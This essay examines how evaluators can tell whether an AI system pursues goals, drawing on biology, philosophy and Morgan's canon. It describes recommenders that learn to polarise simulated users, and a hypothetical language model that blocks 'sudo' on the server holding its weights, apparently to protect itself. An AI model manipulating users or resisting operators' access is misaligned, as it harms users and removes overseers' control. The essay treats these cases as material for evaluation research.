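# Recognizing goal-directed agency in systems that perceive the world differently from us

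## What it means to say that a system pursues a goal

A system is goal-directed to the degree that its behavior is organized around bringing about some outcome. Biologists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1940s about which organisms and machines are goal-directed, and people who test AI systems now face the same question. Observers can usually recognize goals in other humans easily, because other humans see roughly what they see and act at roughly the same speed. Many of the disputed systems take in entirely different information, and observers may not recognize their actions as actions.

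A content recommender is a program that picks which posts or videos appear in a person's feed. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a common design. The input is a table of recent click counts for each type of content and time window. The action is the choice of what to show next, in practice a ranking. Clicks or likes supply the reward during training. If users' preferences have shifted after some months toward whatever keeps them clicking, we can ask whether the recommender was trying to change those preferences or did so without having that goal.

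The drift alone can't settle this, because simulations produce it both ways. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning, a standard method of learning from trial and error, on five simulated users who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each episode ran for 30 recommendations. The users followed a crude rule: seeing an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards. With a left-wing user, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode on centrist and left-wing articles, which exposed the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which such a user seldom clicks, and filled the second half with left-wing ones, which by then drew more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it had no effective way to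 polarize.

A recommender that gives up clicks now to make a user more likely to click later looks like it is pursuing a goal. That sacrifice wasn't necessary, since a simple baseline that recommended at random for a third of the episode and then stuck with the best source earned similar rewards. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that preferences can drift without any such investment. In its simulation, a recommender that optimized long-run engagement drove users' preferences toward one spot, and a myopic recommender, built to satisfy only current desires, pushed them the same way to a lesser degree. Something similar seems to happen on real platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) traces how a temporary content moderation campaign unintentionally left a platform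 lastingly more engaging, because the recommender had learned from the behavior the campaign provoked.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action for each input, and a utility function represents a candidate goal by assigning numbers to outcomes. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, write the policy as $\pi(y_t \mid h)$, the probability of action $y_t$ after the history $h$ of inputs and actions so far, and let the utility function $u$ give every history a number between 0 and 1. We can then use a candidate goal to predict behavior, because a system with that goal should favor the actions that lead to the highest expected total of $u$, with later amounts counting for less.

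The utility function is the observer's hypothesis and need not be written down inside the system. For the recommender, one candidate scores clicks and another scores how far a user's tastes have moved toward some extreme. The training reward is a natural first guess, but it doesn't settle which goal the system pursues. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve performance, and "pursued" only if the learner does act on it. Many incentives are present but never pursued, because the learner has too little data or capacity, or can't see the effects of its actions.

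Agency is the capacity of a bounded system to steer outcomes toward a goal through its own actions. Beyond goal-directedness, it requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and actions that originate within the system. Some definitions require more; the one by Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, also requires norms that the system's activity can meet or fail to meet. Neither agency nor goal-directedness implies consciousness, so a recommender system could plan in detail how to polarize its users without feeling anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, credit a system with intent when an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, and they add that this makes no statement about moral status. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon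 and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish two aspects of how people perceive minds: agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers pain and pleasure. They note that one doesn't automatically bring the other.

### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

The modern debate starts with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the current state and a target state. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event.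 They had in mind negative feedback, in which a system uses signals from the goal to measure the remaining error and correct its output.

A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism pursues a goal because its movement tends toward a final condition, reaching the target. A roulette wheel doesn't, because it is built to produce randomness. A clock doesn't either. The clockmaker had a purpose in designing it, and it runs in perfect order, but its movement doesn't tend toward any final condition. By the same reasoning, a company's wish for user engagement doesn't by itself give its recommendation system a goal.

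Explaining goal pursuit by feedback requires a goal that exists and gives off signals, which is a serious restriction. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) recounts the philosopher Israel Scheffler's objection that people have searched for the Holy Grail. They did so without any signal from the Grail to correct their course. Other philosophers of the period identified goal pursuit by a pattern in the behavior instead. Gerd Sommerhoff emphasized flexibility, the modifying of behavior with respect to a target, and Richard Braithwaite emphasized plasticity, movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence, and these became the two classical marks of goal pursuit.

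Persistence is the tendency to return to a course toward the goal after a disturbance. In Lee and McShea's example, the noise of passing whales diverts a homing torpedo, which turns back toward the ship once they have gone. Plasticity is the tendency to find a way to the goal from many starting points, as the torpedo does whether it starts south or west of its target. Lee and McShea treat both as matters of degree. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a system is to move toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by how much longer its path is than that of a perfectly goal-directed system. The two measures were partly independent, so a single measure may not capture how goal-directed a system is.

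A marble rolled into a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there if someone nudges it up the side. That is persistence, but hardly anyone wants to say that the marble has a goal. Requiring plasticity as well doesn't exclude the marble, since it reaches the bottom from any point on the rim. Nagel therefore added a third requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, fairly calls it somewhat obscure. Roughly, it requires that the disturbance and the correction be separable. An engineer can cut the wire between a torpedo's microphone and its rudder, and the torpedo will then drift off course and stay off. The marble's correction can't be disconnected in this way, because the pull that brings it back follows directly from its position on the slope.

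A newer proposal captures the same intuition by asking what would happen if actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) imagines a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider, whereas an agent, on this account, would change its policy if the consequences of its actions changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the exploitation of users similarly. They compare the policy a recommender learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the recommender exploits its influence. This is probably the best short way to distinguish "trying to" from "merely does", but it is imperfect, because a myopic recommender might also learn a different policy after training on users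 whose preferences had drifted less.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the problem from the observer's side, asking which way of predicting a thing's behavior works best. In the physical stance, the observer predicts from the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. In the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true.

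The physical stance explains a falling stone much better than attributing a goal to it does. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a thrown stone follows, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained, as Orseau and colleagues note. The same reasoning applies to the marble, without any need for orthogonality.

A thermostat is a borderline case. From the physical stance, it is a strip of metal that bends as it cools and closes a circuit. From the design stance, it is a switch that turns on the heating below a set temperature. From the intentional stance, it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder. The last two descriptions are about equally simple, which is why, in Orseau and colleagues' reading, Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. But by Kenton and colleagues'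 test, the thermostat is not an agent, because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if the heater cooled the room.

The intentional stance is useful for predicting what a chess program will do. Predicting its next move from voltages is hopeless, and working through the code is slow. We can often predict the move at once by supposing that the program wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is under threat. Orseau and colleagues add an example from the game of go. The policy network of DeepMind's AlphaGo plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it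 wants to win at go" takes a few words. The intentional stance can therefore be useful even for a system that doesn't look ahead.

We can use the intentional stance to compare two desires that the simulated recommender might have. If we suppose that it wants the next click, we wrongly predict its behavior in the second quarter of the episode, when it shows left-wing users right-wing articles they rarely open. We predict this correctly if we suppose that it wants clicks over the whole episode and believes that these articles will bring more of them later. The design stance is less help here than with a thermostat, because engineers designed the training, not the strategy it produced. Still, Freire and colleagues stress that the intentional stance is a pragmatic device and that adopting it assumes nothing about a system's real nature. Philosophers disagree about whether having a goal requires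 more than being predictable in this way.

Part of that disagreement is about what kind of evidence counts. A behavioral criterion tests for goals using only inputs and outputs, including responses to interventions. A mechanistic criterion uses the system's internal states and how they cause its behavior. Persistence, plasticity and the intentional stance are all behavioral, while orthogonality concerns how the parts are organized. Feedback is harder to classify. Rosenblueth and colleagues called their method behavioristic because it leaves out the object's internal structure, but Lee and McShea classify the same paper as a mechanistic account. Both labels make some sense, since one can detect feedback by moving the ship and watching the torpedo turn, or by opening the torpedo and examining its mechanism. For a recommender, the behavioral evidence is in the logs and the mechanistic evidence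 is in the network's activations.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whichever criterion an evaluator uses, it has to refer to differences that the system can register. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for an organism's perceptual world, the set of differences in its surroundings that it can detect and act on. A recommender has a perceptual world too. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. A human would easily distinguish them, but the recommender can't until their clicks diverge. An observer who describes its behavior as "targeting people interested in politics" is therefore relying on a distinction that the system may be unable to make.

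Human perception also biases how people recognize goals. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of moving triangles and a circle, and the viewers described a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. In later experiments, even simpler motion gave viewers the impression of goals. These impressions depend on visible movement at a human pace. People may therefore miss a real goal when movement is very slow, as in a growing plant, or when the signals are chemicals or click counts. For example, no user watching a single feed would have spotted the three-phase strategy in the simulation.

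An observer can therefore see a goal that is absent or miss one that is present. According to Freire and colleagues' summary, the psychologist Justin Barrett argues that human evolution favored the first mistake because taking a windblown bush for a predator is far less dangerous than taking a predator for a bush. For an evaluator, the first mistake has different consequences. Someone who wrongly concludes that a recommender is trying to shift users' preferences will probably choose the wrong fix. Making the recommender myopic, so that it optimizes only for immediate results, removes its incentive to change users, but in Carroll and colleagues' simulation the myopic recommender shifted their preferences anyway. Wrongly attributing a goal may also matter legally. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the European Union adopted that law, notes that its ban on manipulative techniques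 concerned those used "purposefully".

Missing a goal matters more when the system meets new conditions. The simulated recommender used the same strategy on users it hadn't encountered in training, so an evaluator who had dismissed the early right-wing articles as noise would have been wrong about those users too. Small changes in training can also bring out goal pursuit that earlier tests didn't show. Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms would exploit such side effects. Ordinary algorithms passed, but adding an outer loop that repeatedly copied the best performers among several learners could lead to high rates of failure, even with the reward unchanged. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) warn in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that a system can be strongly directed toward a variable that nobody thought to measure, so a low score may only mean a lack of evidence.

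Morgan's canon, a rule from animal psychology, says not to credit a higher faculty where a lower one will do. Following it makes us less likely to attribute goals to systems that lack them, but more likely to miss real goals. In the recommender's case, we can also protect users before we know whether it aims to change their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, relative to what would have happened under a baseline policy. The limit applies whether the shift is a goal or a by-product. However, it depends on someone choosing the right baseline, and if the recommender is optimizing for changed users, further training may lead it to change them in ways the limit doesn't measure.

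## Finding out what a system senses and what its goal is about

The recommender that couldn't tell Alice from Bob shows why an evaluator has to find out what a system can detect before attributing a goal to it. Biologists faced the same task with animals more than a century ago, and their experimental methods carry over to machines fairly well. Philosophers took up a problem that experiments on the senses don't solve, which is how to tell what a goal is about when several things always occur together in the system's surroundings.

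### The tick and the functional cycle

Von Uexküll's best-known example is a female tick waiting on a twig for a mammal to pass. *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (von Uexküll, 1934) describes her as blind and deaf; her light-sensitive skin guides her up to her perch. When she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, she lets go and drops. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, burrows into the skin and fills herself with blood. If it is cold, she has missed her prey and climbs back up.

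Uexküll analyzed this sequence with what he called the functional cycle. A property of an object acts on the animal's senses, and the animal responds by acting on the object. The action removes the original cue, so the animal stops responding to it. The tick goes through three such cycles in a row. The smell of butyric acid makes her drop onto the mammal's hair. The feel of the hair then replaces the smell as the cue and makes her run about until she reaches bare skin, where warmth replaces the feel of hair and makes her start drilling. A mammal affects its surroundings in hundreds of ways, but in this account only three of them affect the tick, and only in this order.

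When experimenters offered ticks fluids other than blood behind artificial membranes, the ticks drank any fluid of the right temperature, and Uexküll concluded that they have no sense of taste. A tick that has pierced a warm membrane therefore can't tell whether the fluid behind it is blood, though an observer would probably say that the tick wants mammal blood.

Uexküll's list of cues was too short. *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus* (2023) lists carbon dioxide, odors, body heat, infrared radiation and vibration among the signals that waiting ticks use. Some ticks also hunt their hosts actively, according to *Ticks home in on body heat* (2019). Dropping onto a host may not be typical either. *Search for blood or water is influenced by Borrelia burgdorferi* (2015) describes how *Ixodes ricinus* waits on low vegetation with its front legs outstretched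 and grabs an animal that brushes past. Someone who relied on Uexküll's three cues would wrongly expect a tick to be unable to detect a nearby host without butyric acid in the air.

*Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) explains that Uexküll also sometimes used *Umwelt* to mean each creature's private world of experience, which he thought no one else could enter. This kind of research doesn't need that second meaning, and Uexküll himself set experience aside for research purposes. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, a newer translation of the same book, the first task is to find the animal's perception signs, and he doesn't ask how butyric acid smells to the tick.

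### How experimenters established foreign senses

Bees quickly learn to return to a colored card on which they have found sugar. This doesn't prove that they see color, because a color-blind animal could learn to recognize a blue card by its brightness, which also differs from that of most of its surroundings. In 1914, Karl von Frisch published a test that distinguished the two possibilities. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) describes how he first fed bees sugar solution on a colored card, then set the card out without sugar among gray cards of different intensities, 30 at first and later 15. If the bees were going by brightness, at least one of the grays should have looked the same to them as the colored card, and they should have confused the two.

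Von Frisch tested bees with 16 colored cards, and they recognized most of the colors but mistook red for black, according to *Charles Henry Turner and the cognitive behavior of bees* (Giurfa, Giurfa de Brito and colleagues, 2021). Turner, an American zoologist, had published experiments on bee color vision in 1910 that failed because he used red. He put honey in red cones and boxes and sometimes set out blue or green ones without honey. Red was vivid to him, and nobody yet knew that bees are blind to it. The bees kept going to the red cones and boxes, but they may only have been picking out dark objects.

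The gray cards didn't convince everyone. *How Bees Discriminate a Pattern of Two Colours from Its Mirror Image* (2015) describes how Hess, a contemporary of von Frisch, put his patterns behind glass to exclude odors and found that bees trained on yellow couldn't distinguish it from other colors. But later evidence makes color vision in bees hard to deny. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues recount how Karl Daumer mixed two lights from different parts of the spectrum and found an intermediate color that bees couldn't distinguish from the mixture. He inferred that bees have three primary colors. Recordings from single cells in the bee's eye later showed three types of receptor, most sensitive to ultraviolet, blue and green, within the ranges that Daumer's experiments had suggested. Von Frisch's design is still in use. *Dim-light colour vision in the facultatively nocturnal Asian giant honeybee,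 Apis dorsata* (2023) combines a version that uses gray stimuli with a second test that uses other colors.

Von Frisch knew which sense he was testing, but nobody knew what a Berlin horse named Hans was sensing when he tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. His owner, Mr. von Osten, believed that Hans could read, count and calculate. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports how he found the signal.

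Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer correctly when no one present knew the answer. When he showed Hans number cards that no person could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8 percent of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98 percent of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans answered correctly in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the answer.

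So Hans was getting the answer from the people around him. Von Osten thought the horse's hearing was acute enough to pick up questions that the questioner asked only in his head. Pfungst found that Hans did just as well when the questioner didn't ask the question at all, even silently, so the signal had to come later, during the tapping. He then put large blinders on the horse. Hans was right in 2 of 35 trials when he definitely couldn't see the questioner, and in 89 percent of 56 trials when he could.

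An earlier series with smaller blinders had nearly given the opposite result. Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials the observers couldn't decide whether he had succeeded. He answered correctly in 72 percent of those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see, which made it look as if the horse didn't need his eyes.

Pfungst saw that von Osten bent forward slightly after giving a problem and jerked his head up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. Pfungst then made them on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans reacted accurately to the head jerk from up to three and a half meters away, but never answered correctly from beyond four and a half meters. Raising an arm or a placard also stopped the tapping,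 but moving the head sideways did not.

These experiments let us describe quite exactly what Hans was doing. He tapped while a person nearby leaned forward and stopped when something near the person's head moved up. That description doesn't include arithmetic, yet people could predict his answers very well by assuming he worked out the sum, as long as the questioner knew the answer.

### Doing the same with an AI system

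With an AI system, the first step is easier than with an animal, because engineers usually know what data reaches it. For a language model, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of words, and gives the model a number for each token rather than the letters. A full list of inputs also includes text that the user may not see, such as the operator's instructions and the results of searches or programs the model has run, along with any images or sound. The outputs are usually tokens too, some of which other software carries out as commands. Listing the inputs also shows what the model doesn't receive, such as a direct signal of how much time has passed. Unless something in the text gives the time, the model gets the same input whether a minute or a month passes between two messages.

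The next step is to change one input and keep the others fixed, as Pfungst did when he hid the questioner from the horse but let it hear him. If a model consistently behaves differently when only the date changes, it is using the date. But changing inputs one at a time can miss cues that work mainly in combination. Carbon dioxide and odors from microbes on deer attract western black-legged ticks more strongly together than the sum of their separate effects, so a test of either one alone would underestimate its importance.

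Comparing chosen pairs of inputs often reveals more. Some pairs look the same to people but differ for the system. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical on the screen, but they have different character codes and usually become different tokens. If swapping them changes what a model does, the transcript won't show a reader why. Other pairs look different to people but are the same for the system, as red and black cards were for von Frisch's bees. A model that receives only the text of a document can't respond to its font. If its behavior still varies consistently with the font, the list of inputs is incomplete, just as Hans's success behind small blinders meant that he could still see the questioner.

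Image classifiers can use patterns that people overlook. Engineers already knew that tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a network mistake a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to a large collection of small photographs and gave each one the label that matched the alteration. To a person, the collection looked mislabeled, with dogs marked as cats. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures labeled 63 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would have given 10 percent. In a stricter version, where the visible content of each picture consistently pointed to a wrong label, the new network still reached 44 percent. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs, even though people don't notice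 them.

Later work narrowed this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed alterations that fool a network but teach a new network nothing useful, so some of these errors don't reflect useful patterns. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the hidden patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. The patterns may therefore depend partly on the method of training. People can also perceive the patterns to some degree. The same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues asked people which of two slightly altered photographs looked more like, say, a cat, and the answers agreed with the alterations somewhat more often than chance.

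Once we know what a system responds to, we can restate the candidate goal in those terms. "Hans wants to give the right answer" becomes "Hans taps until the questioner's head goes up", and the two versions predict different behavior when the questioner is wrong. The restated goal can refer to more than raw inputs, because a system can work out things it never receives directly. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, keeps track of the board. An agent that can run programs can also extend its senses, for instance by looking up the character code of a suspicious letter "a", so a list of its current inputs is a poor guide to what it will be able to detect an hour later.

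### What the frog is snapping at

Even complete knowledge of what a system detects can leave its goal unclear. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes. In its usual surroundings such things are often flies, so the frog gets fed. We could say that it is after flies, food, or small dark moving things. All three descriptions fit when it catches a fly. But if an experimenter flicks a bit of dark plastic past the frog and it snaps at that, the snap is a mistake under the first two descriptions and a success under the third.

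Philosophers usually discuss the case as a question about what the frog's brain state represents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the main answers. Fred Dretske started from the idea of indication. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if, given certain background conditions, $C$ is certain to hold whenever $R$ occurs:

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

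A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop indicating this if squirrels also rang doorbells. Because indication in this sense can't be wrong, it can't by itself explain how a representation can be. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating, meaning roughly what evolution or learning recruited it to indicate.

He then found a difficulty with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria need water without oxygen and contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downward toward the north, so following it north leads the bacteria to the oxygen-poor mud on the bottom. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them upward instead, into water with oxygen, which kills them. This is an error if the function of their magnets is to indicate oxygen-free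 water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favored the magnets for doing both, since they indicated oxygen-free water by indicating the direction of the field.

Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, no fixed list of nearer cues can be what it represents. Barry Loewer objected that the list of cues is complete once the animal dies. The requirement also seems to rule out mistakes by innate senses, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for representing anything. It still suggests a useful test of plasticity, which is to remove a system's usual cue and see whether it finds another way to the same outcome. A bacterium that can steer only by a magnet would fail this test.

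Ruth Millikan answered the question about the frog by looking at what uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system uses it, and evolution preserved that system because frogs caught food often enough when they snapped. So the signal means "frog food", even though it was never perfectly reliable, and a frog that snaps at plastic is wrong. The course notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* apply the same reasoning to the bacteria. Their magnets helped them by moving them away from oxygen, so their signal means something like "this way is away from oxygen".

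One objection is that this makes the content too specific. An infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog's ancestors, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow standing nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow around". Paul Pietroski raised another objection with a story about imaginary color-blind animals, the kimu. A mutation makes some of them enjoy the sight of red, and these kimu climb a hill every morning to see it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu's brain means roughly that there are fewer snorf this way. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this consequence and still defends her theory.

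Karen Neander instead ties content to what the senses evolved to respond to. The frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for that. On her view, the frog represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu represent red. A frog can still be wrong, as when one with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has yet offered a convincing solution.

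An evaluator can use both answers, because they serve different purposes. Neander's is better for predicting what a system will do in new surroundings, as the kimu with the flag illustrate. Millikan's explains why the behavior exists and gives a standard for judging when it fails. But applying that standard requires knowing the behavior's history, which people can get wrong. In the standard account, all magnetic bacteria in the northern hemisphere swim north and down when there is too much oxygen. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports that researchers found large numbers in a Cape Cod pond that swam toward magnetic south instead, which should take them up toward more oxygen. These bacteria may behave differently in the pond than they did in the laboratory, but nobody can confidently say that their magnets are for getting away from oxygen.

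### The agent that ran past the coin

Inferring an AI system's goal from the reward it was trained on is risky, even though its training history is on record. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2022 by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which it has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles and monsters well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

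By Millikan's reasoning, the agent's behavior is about the coin, because training rewarded reaching the coin, and running past it is an error. By Neander's, the behavior is more plausibly about getting to the right, and only that description predicts what the agent does when the coin is moved. Knowing the agent's inputs wouldn't have been enough to tell the two goals apart, because it received the whole picture, including the coin. Someone had to separate the coin from the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

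The same paper describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it usually went to the gem. They hadn't specified whether color or shape should matter, and training had led the agent to favor color.

Researchers have since found such failures in other kinds of systems. Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected penalties. They also showed the language model Gopher examples of arithmetic problems in which the model asks for missing values before answering. When given problems with no missing values, Gopher still asked a question first.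 In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ways of choosing training levels for simple grid worlds. When levels that distinguished the intended goal from a wrong one were rare, choosing levels at random produced agents with the wrong goal. Choosing levels where the agent fell far short of the best possible result prevented this more reliably, but not always.

### This cheese, any cheese, or something yellow

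Moving the coin distinguishes two candidate goals, but not others. An agent that wants to keep moving right and one that wants to reach the end of the level will both run past the coin. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this problem has no natural stopping point. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese in a maze might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. If the statements $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ describe a goal, it is hard to show that the system isn't pursuing a narrower goal that also requires $p_{n+1}$. They think that settling this would take precise definitions of the goals, which are impractical outside toy examples.

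They are right that no experiment can exclude every narrower goal, but many of the individual questions are easy to test. To find out whether the mouse wants that particular piece of cheese, we can swap it for another. Many other distinctions don't affect behavior because the mouse can't detect them. If two cheeses look, smell and taste the same to it, there is no point in asking which one it prefers. The most important distinctions to test are between goals that are likely to lead to different behavior when people use the system. If a CoinRun agent will only ever play levels with the coin at the end, it hardly matters whether it wants the coin.

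Rajcic and Søgaard also warn against tying goals too closely to what a system detects. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while being aware only that it is searching for something yellow, and they would still say that it is directed toward cheese. Likewise, an astronaut who thinks she is flying to the Evening Star is flying to Venus. On this view, a system's surroundings partly determine its goal. This is reasonable as long as the yellow things in the maze are cheese, but it doesn't predict what the mouse will do with a yellow block. If the mouse keeps going back to the block, "something yellow" was the better description of its goal. If it sniffs the block once and moves on, it is checking for more than color, much as a tick that lands on something cold climbs back up its twig.

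A parallel case from AI safety is a language model that tries to block the use of "sudo", a command that gives someone administrator rights on a computer, on the server that holds the model's weights. The model might be protecting its weights, resisting interference of any kind, or reacting to the word "sudo", which often appears in stories about hacking. An evaluator can rename the real command and give the name "sudo" to a harmless program. If the model blocks the harmless program and lets the renamed command through, it is reacting to the word.

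## Choosing a default explanation: Morgan's canon and its critics

Suppose an evaluator renames "sudo" and finds that the model blocks the renamed command and ignores the harmless program. The model isn't just reacting to the word, but at least two explanations remain. It may be protecting its weights, or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story in which a computer resists its operators. When the evidence doesn't yet favor either, the evaluator's conclusion depends largely on which explanation is the default, meaning the one that stands until evidence defeats it. Animal psychologists have debated this choice for more than a century, mostly by arguing about Morgan's canon.

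### Morgan's dog and the garden gate

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that opened the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident, and escaping this way eventually became a habit. New World Encyclopedia's *C. Lloyd Morgan* adds that he recorded the steps by which the dog gradually improved, so he could show that the trick required no insight. Someone who saw only the finished trick could easily have thought that the dog understood latches.

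Morgan's best-known statement of his rule, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), says that we may not interpret an action as the result of a "higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the result of one lower on the psychological scale. In 1903 he reworded the rule so that it applies only if the lower interpretation is a fair one. He also added a rider, quoted in full in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*, that the canon doesn't exclude higher processes if we already have independent evidence that the animal has them. The canon therefore doesn't oblige us to think the worst of other people. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* quotes Morgan's reply to one objection, in which he said we already know that a neighbor may act from a higher or a lower motive. If we knew as much about an animal's faculties, he said, the scientific problem would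 be solved.

Morgan's dispute with the naturalist George Romanes shows how he used the rule. Romanes thought that dogs have a general idea of "good-for-eating", separate from any particular food. According to Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, Morgan replied that a dog only has to recognize particular things as good to eat, and that he knew of no independent evidence that it could think about edibility in the abstract. Recognizing food is still a mental ability, so Morgan was choosing between two mental explanations rather than between a mental and a mechanical one.

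Many later readers took the canon for a version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, reports that 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks made this mistake, and that only three described the canon accurately overall. Morgan had warned against this reading on the page after he stated the rule, writing that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought that the simplest explanation of an animal's behavior was often a human one. If you catch a dog chewing your shoe and it won't look at you, the simplest explanation is that it knows it has done wrong. According to *Revisiting Morgan's Canon*, the rule was meant to keep people from explanations of that kind. The simplest explanation of a chatbot that writes "please don't turn me off" is likewise that it wants to stay on.

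### What makes an explanation simpler

People who treat the canon as a rule of simplicity disagree about what makes an explanation simple. Some prefer the explanation with the fewest cognitive processes, and others the one with the fewest evolutionary changes. Still others rank the processes, placing associative learning, in which an animal links a signal or an action with what follows it, below abilities such as imagination or understanding other minds. Another reading, not based on simplicity, treats the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to animals. On this reading, researchers have to show that basic mechanisms can't account for a behavior before they credit the animal with something more human. Thomas objects that Morgan himself reasoned from human minds to animal ones, because the human mind is the only one we know first hand.

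The philosopher Elliott Sober showed in 2005 that two of these standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose chimpanzees and humans both solve a puzzle, and humans solve it by reasoning about causes. If we prefer the explanation with fewer processes, we should say chimpanzees solve it by associative learning alone, since crediting them with causal reasoning as well gives them two processes instead of one. If we prefer the explanation with fewer evolutionary changes, we should say chimpanzees reason about causes too, because that ability could have evolved once, in an ancestor of both species, whereas two different ways of solving the puzzle would have had to evolve separately.

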